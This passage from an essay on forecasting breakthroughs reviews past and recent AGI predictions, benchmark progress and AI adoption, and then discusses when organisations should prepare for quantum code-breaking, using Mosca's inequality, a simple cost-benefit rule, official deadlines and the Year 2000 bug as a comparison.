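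Muehlhauser thinks the investors of the 1980s mostly expected useful programs for narrow tasks, not human-level machines. If he is right, we can learn little from the decade about how reliable AGI forecasts are, although people often count it as the second time AGI failed to arrive. He also found that many senior researchers had learned from the first disappointment. They coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, while funding was still coming in, to warn against overpromising again.

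### The sceptics' mistakes

Lighthill was right about the promises but too gloomy about some of the technology. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach". By the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read the handwritten amounts on cheques.

In his 1965 report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus likened AI researchers to alchemists, whose early success in extracting mercury from what looked like dirt encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor but found it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with explicit rules. Today's leading systems run on digital computers but learn from examples. His comparison fits this development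 better than he intended, because physicists eventually learned to change one element into another using methods the alchemists didn't have.

In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made an unusually careful forecast that proved correct. He wrote that neural networks had a long-range future but that he did not expect spectacular results from them in the next decade or two. He also warned that people who extrapolate from past trends predict faster trains and overlook the aeroplane.

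Later experts underestimated progress over much shorter periods. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top player on equal terms. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, did it in March 2016.

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said Mars might be overpopulated in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. He gave no date for dangerous AI, so nobody can score the remark as a forecast. The comparison depends on both problems being about equally remote, and that assumption looks much weaker now that AI systems have gone from labelling photographs to writing working software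 while Mars still has no inhabitants.

### Three readings of history

Yudkowsky, Ord and Russell all use flight and fission to argue that experts may get no warning of a breakthrough. Yudkowsky makes the strongest claim. In his 2017 essay, he argues that a technology arrives when the world's best-informed people work out how to build it, so an ordinary specialist's feeling that it is difficult is poor evidence of when it will arrive. He predicts that AGI will have no "fire alarm", meaning no advance sign that everyone accepts as a reason to act.

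Russell's own timeline in *Human Compatible* (2019) is about eighty years, which he calls more conservative than that of most AI researchers. But he thinks it could be much shorter if only one idea is missing, as Szilard's idea of the nuclear chain reaction was in 1933. Ord concludes in *The Precipice* that researchers regard AGI as plausible within a decade and more likely than not within a century. He estimates about a one in ten chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within the next hundred years from which humanity never recovers.

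Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who scores his own predictions every January, draws almost the opposite lesson. His 2017 essay in MIT Technology Review starts from the forecaster Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His example is GPS. The first satellites went up in 1978, the programme was nearly cancelled several times, and the American armed forces first used it as planned in 1991. Now farmers use it to plant seeds and power companies to synchronise the grid.

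Brooks thinks people misjudge AI partly because they mistake performance for competence. If someone tells you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, you can assume they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a baby could play. A program that could label the photograph in 2017 couldn't answer those questions. He also warns against assuming that rapid growth will continue. The storage in a $400 iPod doubled repeatedly, from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. Ten more years of yearly doubling would have given about 160,000 gigabytes, but the largest iPhone of 2017 had 256, because people didn't need to carry more music.

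In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. For almost forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, factories gained little from electric power. A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning long overhead shafts, and replacing the engine with an electric motor changed nothing else. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which also meant retraining staff.

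Yudkowsky expects experts to fail to predict what will be impossible even two years ahead, and to still disagree about AGI when it is close. Brooks expects AI systems that give impressive demonstrations to have surprising gaps in ability, and wide use to take far longer than researchers think. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to take decades to change, even if laboratories make rapid progress.

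### Capability since 2017

Yudkowsky tested his own claim at a conference. Most of the leading researchers on a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, and he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, one named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another named a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a word refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".

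The Winograd forecast seems to have been correct, but only just. The best published scores were still around 70% at the beginning of 2019, when the two years ended, and researchers reported 90% before the end of that year.

The International Mathematical Olympiad gave a clearer test of several forecasters at once. Aaronson has mocked the idea of dismissing GPT in 2020 because it couldn't do primary-school maths. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the olympiad's six problems, enough for a gold medal. In a public exchange that began in 2021, Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance of happening by 2025, while Paul Christiano, a researcher who expected smoother progress, gave it 8%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, AI experts gave it 8.6% and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier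 questions, gave it 2.3%.

The result favors Yudkowsky over Christiano by a likelihood ratio of at least 2 to 1, and over the superforecasters by about 7 to 1. One result can't establish that he is a good forecaster, and he too thought the event would probably not happen.

Other forecasters have also expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition maths problems. They expected the best program to solve about 13% by the middle of 2022, and it solved 50%. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that people also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in a tournament on the prediction site Metaculus, although they could win money for being accurate. Its author warned that nobody else had checked the results thoroughly.

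The largest recent jump was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the aim, and people can solve all of the games. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the same software to connect the model to the games. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

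Brooks's examples are now badly out of date as a result. Current chatbots can look at the photograph of the park and answer all his questions about Frisbees. He had also complained that game-playing programs could not cope with a small change in the rules, and ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can cope with rules it has never seen. Like Rutherford, Brooks accurately described the methods of his time, but his account of the systems of 2017 was a poor guide to what later methods would do.

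The "fire alarm" prediction has held up only in part. In 2017 Yudkowsky imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI pointing out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation or write a computer science paper. AI systems now do both, and experts still disagree about how close AGI is. But he also expected that people would be embarrassed to say AGI was ten or fifteen years away until it was very near. The heads of several leading AI companies have said such things openly for years, and in 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Either AGI is very near or he misjudged what people would be willing to say.

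### Why a benchmark can jump

Benchmark scores often rise suddenly because a task counts only if the system gets nearly all of it right. Suppose a game takes 20 correct decisions in a row. A system that gets each decision right 77% of the time will finish 0.77²⁰, or about 0.5%, of its games. If it improves to 97.7%, it will finish about 63%. ARC Prize's scoring is more complicated than this, but the example shows how steady improvement in a component measure can barely change the overall score at first and then raise it sharply. Error rates in quantum computing behave similarly.

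The score also depends on the harness, the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison with earlier models, and said it was not claiming that the system was AGI.

Even a perfect score on one task doesn't show how much else a system can do. Many researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that a machine that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess. Yudkowsky explains that such mistakes recur because nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. A machine's success may therefore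 reflect both progress in AI and a task that required less intelligence than people thought.

He thought AlphaGo was a more worrying sign than the chess computer because its methods were more general. By the same reasoning, a single newer model that does well on mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games is stronger evidence of general ability than three programs that each do one of these. It is still weak evidence about work that takes months, depends on other people or has no clear score, because the benchmarks leave such work out.

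### Adoption since 2023

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists, although many of them use AI. Hinton made the mistake Brooks described, because reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks. Radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses.

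Brooks criticized a claim that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. He noted that no robots were doing those jobs at the time. Almost ten years later, around a million people in the United States still do this kind of work.

Figures on AI use can support either side, depending on what they measure. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of businesses reporting that they use AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026.

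Counts of AI users and of companies using AI don't measure how far anyone has reorganised their work, which is what made the difference with electricity. Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe a week counts as a user. A company counts if it uses AI for anything, and in a simple count of companies a bakery counts the same as a supermarket chain. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about a survey from August 2024, in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

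If the Census figure keeps rising by four points every eight months, it will reach 80% in just under ten years. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then faster, and on such a curve through the same two figures it would take about seven years. Electric motors took twenty years to go from supplying about a quarter of the power in American factories in 1909 to about four-fifths in 1929. Two survey results are very little to extrapolate from, and using a chatbot is a much smaller change than rewiring a factory. Still, the figures suggest that AI is spreading through businesses faster than electricity did, but much more slowly than ChatGPT's growth would imply.

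The history of electricity could help predict how quickly AI will be adopted and still be useless for predicting how capable it will become. Bartha would ask what delayed the adoption of electricity. Factories had to change their buildings, machines and staff, and many companies that want to use AI face similar problems. But the layout of factories had no effect on how quickly engineers improved generators. Similarly, a hospital or bank that is slow to adopt AI does little to slow an AI laboratory, except by bringing in less money for research.

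The comparison could also be wrong about adoption. A factory owner had to buy motors and wait for wiring, while a new AI model reaches existing customers over the internet on the day of its release. If AI systems can eventually do much of the reorganising themselves, the main cause of the delay will be weaker than it was in 1900. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that laws, customers and the need to test dangerous applications would still slow adoption. Their view would be hard to defend if most large companies rebuilt their work around AI within a few years and national productivity rose sharply. The Census question can't show whether this has happened, so its results have not yet tested the most important part of their prediction.

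### Forecasters who still expect decades

The experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026 do not expect AGI soon. Their median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Together, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Brooks has predicted that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

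The panel's definition of AGI partly explains the late dates. The system must be better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, so one occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay it. Small changes in wording can also greatly shift such dates. In an earlier survey of 352 AI researchers, those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of it within 44 years. Others were asked the same question about every occupation and gave a 50% chance within 121 years, though the two questions mean almost the same thing. The second group had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later.

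Experts who have underestimated benchmark progress may well be predicting AGI too late as well, so it is reasonable to move their date of 2050 somewhat earlier. Nobody knows how much earlier, because their errors so far concern tests that a computer can mark quickly, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about work that nobody has found a way to test.

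## When should one prepare without knowing the date?

People can agree on whether to prepare for a technology now even if they disagree by decades about when it will arrive. A homeowner buys fire insurance without predicting a fire, because the decision depends on the chance of a fire, the damage it would do and the price of the policy. Cryptographers similarly decided to prepare for quantum computers long before anyone could estimate when they would arrive.

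Bernstein was a graduate student when he heard Shor present his algorithm in May 1994, and he saw no reason to act on it. Hardly anyone encrypted internet traffic at the time, so an eavesdropper could read it without a quantum computer. As more people began to use RSA and elliptic curves, there was more to lose, and Bernstein hoped that some physical obstacle would stop quantum computers from working. He studied the research and concluded by the end of 2002 that it described in detail how to build one. He still thought the calculations might contain an error, or the manufacturing might take another hundred years. But as he writes in *As expensive as a plane flight*, "maybe" was no excuse for failing to prepare. In 2003 he coined the term "post-quantum cryptography".

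### Mosca's inequality

Mosca, who gave the one in seven forecast for RSA-2048, also devised a simple test of whether it is already too late to start. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until a machine can break the old encryption. The replacement will come too late if

x + y > z

Suppose a drug company's research must stay secret for 10 years, replacing its encryption will take 7, and the machine will arrive in 15. If the company starts now, it will send its last message under the old encryption in year 7. That message must stay secret until year 17, two years after the machine arrives, so the company should have started two years ago.

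It should still start at once. Anything it sends before year 5 will be at least ten years old when the machine arrives, and no longer sensitive. Only the messages from years 5 to 7 are exposed, but each year of delay would expose another year of messages.

The number x matters because attackers can copy encrypted traffic today and keep it until they can read it. Upgrading the encryption later doesn't protect the copy. Mosca (2015) therefore argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that systems for long-term secrets must upgrade earlier than others. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the NSA claims that attackers are already collecting traffic to decrypt later. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, since copying a message leaves the original unchanged.

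Nobody knows z, but the company only needs to estimate the chance that the machine will arrive within x + y years, which is 17 in this example. Experts in the Global Risk Institute's latest survey gave an average chance of 51% to 70% within 15 years. A shop whose orders stay sensitive for one year, and which needs another year to change its encryption, has to consider only the next two years and can reasonably wait.

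The same sum shows who can wait for a warning. If builders doubled the size of their machines every year, a quantum computer might genuinely factor a 128-bit number about five years before one factored RSA-2048. That warning would come early enough for the shop but twelve years too late for the drug company.

An organisation usually has more control over y than over the other two numbers. National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* therefore advises company boards to ask how long they would need to find and replace their encryption, rather than when the machine will arrive.

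### Why signatures are different

A forger needs a quantum computer at the time of the forgery. If a laptop checked and installed a software update in 2026, forging the update's signature in 2040 cannot change what was installed. For most signatures x is therefore zero, and the replacement is late only if y is greater than z. Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, says that while a quantum computer is far off, replacing signatures adds effort without benefit.

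But y can be long. Many devices check their built-in software against a key that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware, and the owner may have to replace the device to change that key. A machine bought this year and used for twenty years could therefore need protection against the quantum computers of the 2040s.

Websites will take years to switch too, because browsers, servers and the companies that vouch for a site's identity all have to change. Sites must also turn off the old method, or an attacker could trick two computers into using it. Then they have to replace any passwords the old method exposed.

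Forged signatures can also do more damage than broken encryption. An attacker who decrypts old traffic can read secrets, while one who can forge a software update can run their own programs on other people's computers. Google and Cloudflare both began by replacing encryption, but in 2026 they made signatures the priority. Cloudflare infers from Google's change that Google is worried about a code-breaking machine as early as 2030.

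### When is preparation worth the cost?

Mosca's inequality shows whether a replacement would come too late, but not whether it is worth paying for. A simple rule for that is to prepare when

probability × avoidable loss > cost

Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing £20 million, and spending £1 million on preparation would prevent the loss. The expected saving is 0.1 × £20 million, or £2 million, which is twice the cost. Preparing breaks even at a probability of 1/20, or 5%, so someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% should both prepare, even though they disagree about the forecast. Rabi reasoned this way when he told Fermi that ten per cent is not remote if you may die of it.

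Aaronson's advice follows the same reasoning. Semafor reported that he thought "it would be wise" to move to post-quantum cryptography by 2029, because useful quantum computers could plausibly exist by then. He could give this advice without thinking that they probably would.

The rule counts only the loss that preparation can prevent. It excludes traffic that attackers have already copied, because spending now can't protect it. If preparation prevented only half of the £20 million loss, the expected saving would be £1 million, and preparation would only just be worth the cost.

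The rule can also help decide whether to wait for better products. If waiting a year would save £200,000 on the replacement, the delay is worth it only if it raises the chance of losing £20 million by less than one percentage point.

The decision to prepare should depend on the probability that the old encryption fails for any reason. The new standards don't depend on factoring, so they would also protect against somebody finding a fast way to factor on ordinary computers. The rumours of November 2026 were apparently false, but one security executive told Infosecurity Magazine that he thought they had prompted the NSA to call for faster action in December.

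### Deadlines

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on secret keys and two for signatures. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) gives its plan for retiring the old methods. NIST will "deprecate" RSA and similar systems after 2030, meaning people may keep using them at their own risk, and will disallow them under its standards after 2035.

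An American executive order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), sets earlier dates for the most sensitive federal systems. The British dates come from the National Cyber Security Centre, and the European ones from Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Has a Deadline*:

| Who set the deadline | What has to move | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
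| Cloudflare | All its products | 2029 |
| United States | Most sensitive federal systems | End of 2030 for keys, end of 2031 for signatures |
| United States | Remaining federal systems | 2035 |
| European Union | High-risk uses | End of 2030 |
| United Kingdom | Highest-priority systems | 2031 |
| United Kingdom | All systems | 2035 |

Google's March 2026 announcement, *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, sets a target date for finishing the migration but gives no date for the arrival of a code-breaking machine. ITPro's *Google just revised its 'Q-Day' timeline* treated that deadline as a forecast, reporting it as a warning that such a machine could arrive by 2029.

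The official deadlines are ambitious by past standards. NIST found that earlier changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full adoption, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. At that pace, counting from August 2024, full adoption would come between 2034 and 2044.

Some data may still be protected too late. A message sent with the old encryption in 2035 that must stay secret for ten years will be safe only if nobody can break that encryption before 2045. Governments have reduced this problem by making the most sensitive systems switch to new encryption first.

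### How much has moved

Web traffic has moved quickly to post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare reported it on 33% of its connections in January 2025 and on more than 65% of its human traffic in April 2026, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Both cover only encryption, so they don't show how many websites have replaced their digital signatures.

Most organisations have done much less. In a survey that the consultancy Bain & Company published in January 2026, 71% expected quantum attacks within five years, but 90% had no systems to defend against them and only one in ten had a plan. In October the US government's auditors found that federal agencies had not prepared adequately either, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*.

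These figures are compatible because a few companies can upgrade web encryption for everyone else. When a browser maker and Cloudflare both turn on the new method, millions of connections change without users doing anything. But nobody can do the same for an organisation's old databases, payment terminals and door locks, which its staff have to find one by one. Most of the organisations in Bain's survey were waiting to see what happened and hoping that someone else would solve the problem, which has partly happened for web traffic.

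### Could this justify preparing for anything?

The decision rule is easy to abuse. Under it, a one in 100 million chance of a disaster that would cost £1 billion justifies spending up to £10 on prevention. If the loss is a million times larger, the same chance justifies spending up to £10 million. Nobody can prove that the chance is smaller than that, so people could use the rule to demand almost any precaution by imagining a large enough loss.

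To prevent this, the probability has to rest on evidence that could have turned out the other way. Bernstein could have found the flaw he was hoping for, and Google's larger surface codes could have been less reliable than its smaller ones, but neither happened. These results are much better grounds for spending money than the fact that nobody has ruled out a disaster, though they don't give an exact probability.

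There must also be something useful to do now. Andrew Ng's example of overpopulation on Mars does not meet this condition. Cryptographers in 2003 had a specific task, designing and testing replacements, and it took more than twenty years.

### Is the effort needed elsewhere?

Even Bernstein finds it understandable that Gutmann objects to taking effort away from stopping present attacks. A precaution can pass the decision rule and still be a poor use of money. If £1 spent on preventing password theft avoids £5 of losses, and £1 spent on post-quantum cryptography avoids £2, an organisation that can't afford both should start with password theft.

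Gutmann's complaint is much weaker where upgrading takes little effort or money. OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to control computers remotely, included post-quantum encryption in 2022, so many administrators got it through an ordinary update. An organisation can also avoid buying equipment twice by choosing hardware that supports post-quantum encryption at its next routine replacement.

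People disagree about how hard the rest will be. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has said the change will make fixing the Millennium Bug look easy. Bernstein, who writes post-quantum software himself, thinks bureaucracy makes the work sound harder than it is. They may both be right, since Bernstein's examples are easily updated programs and Whitehouse was talking about a whole country's systems.

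### What if the replacement fails?

A company that had switched to SIKE alone in 2021 would have replaced encryption that nobody could break with encryption that researchers broke the next year. It could have avoided this with a hybrid, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. If the company had combined SIKE with elliptic curves, it would have been no worse off after the attack than before it switched.

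Hybrids need more computing power, and they fail if a quantum computer breaks the old method and somebody also finds an attack on the new one. NIST has therefore chosen a backup for its main encryption standard and is still evaluating nine more signature designs, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*. Engineers can also build systems that let them change the algorithm without rebuilding everything else, a property called cryptographic agility.

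Anthropic's November 2026 attack on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards, was an early test of this approach. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that the NSA responded in December by urging faster migration while still recommending lattice-based methods. That is reasonable as long as the attack remains impractical, but an organisation that couldn't change its encryption again would have a much weaker case for moving early.

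### The Year 2000 bug

To save memory, programmers used to store years as two digits, so in 2000 a computer might read "00" as 1900. *How seriously is your business taking the 'Q-Day' threat* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reports that people spent $300 billion fixing the problem and largely averted a crisis. Others concluded from the quiet New Year that the danger had been exaggerated. They pointed out that countries such as Italy had spent much less and also had few serious failures. Defenders of the spending answered that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that others had repaired.

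A quiet New Year in 2000 was likely whether the repairs had worked or there had been little to repair, so it did little to settle whether the repairs had been needed. Engineers could get better evidence before the date by setting a test computer's clock forward and seeing what failed. A failure showed that the fault was real, but not that repairing it in advance was worth the cost.

Organisations cannot test RSA today against a future quantum computer, but they can record why they are preparing, which measurements would make them speed up or slow down, and what they expect preparation to cost. Others can then judge the decision by what the organisations knew at the time.

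In *Yikes, Encryption's Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (2026), the digital rights group EFF concedes that the Year 2000 bug is an imperfect comparison for the quantum threat to encryption. The bug had a known date, and a repair on 31 December 1999 was still in time, but nobody knows when a quantum computer will break RSA, and a repair the day before would not protect messages recorded in earlier years. Failures in 2000 would also have been hard to hide, whereas an intelligence agency that could read old messages would try to keep it secret, so the public might think for years that a real danger had been a false alarm.
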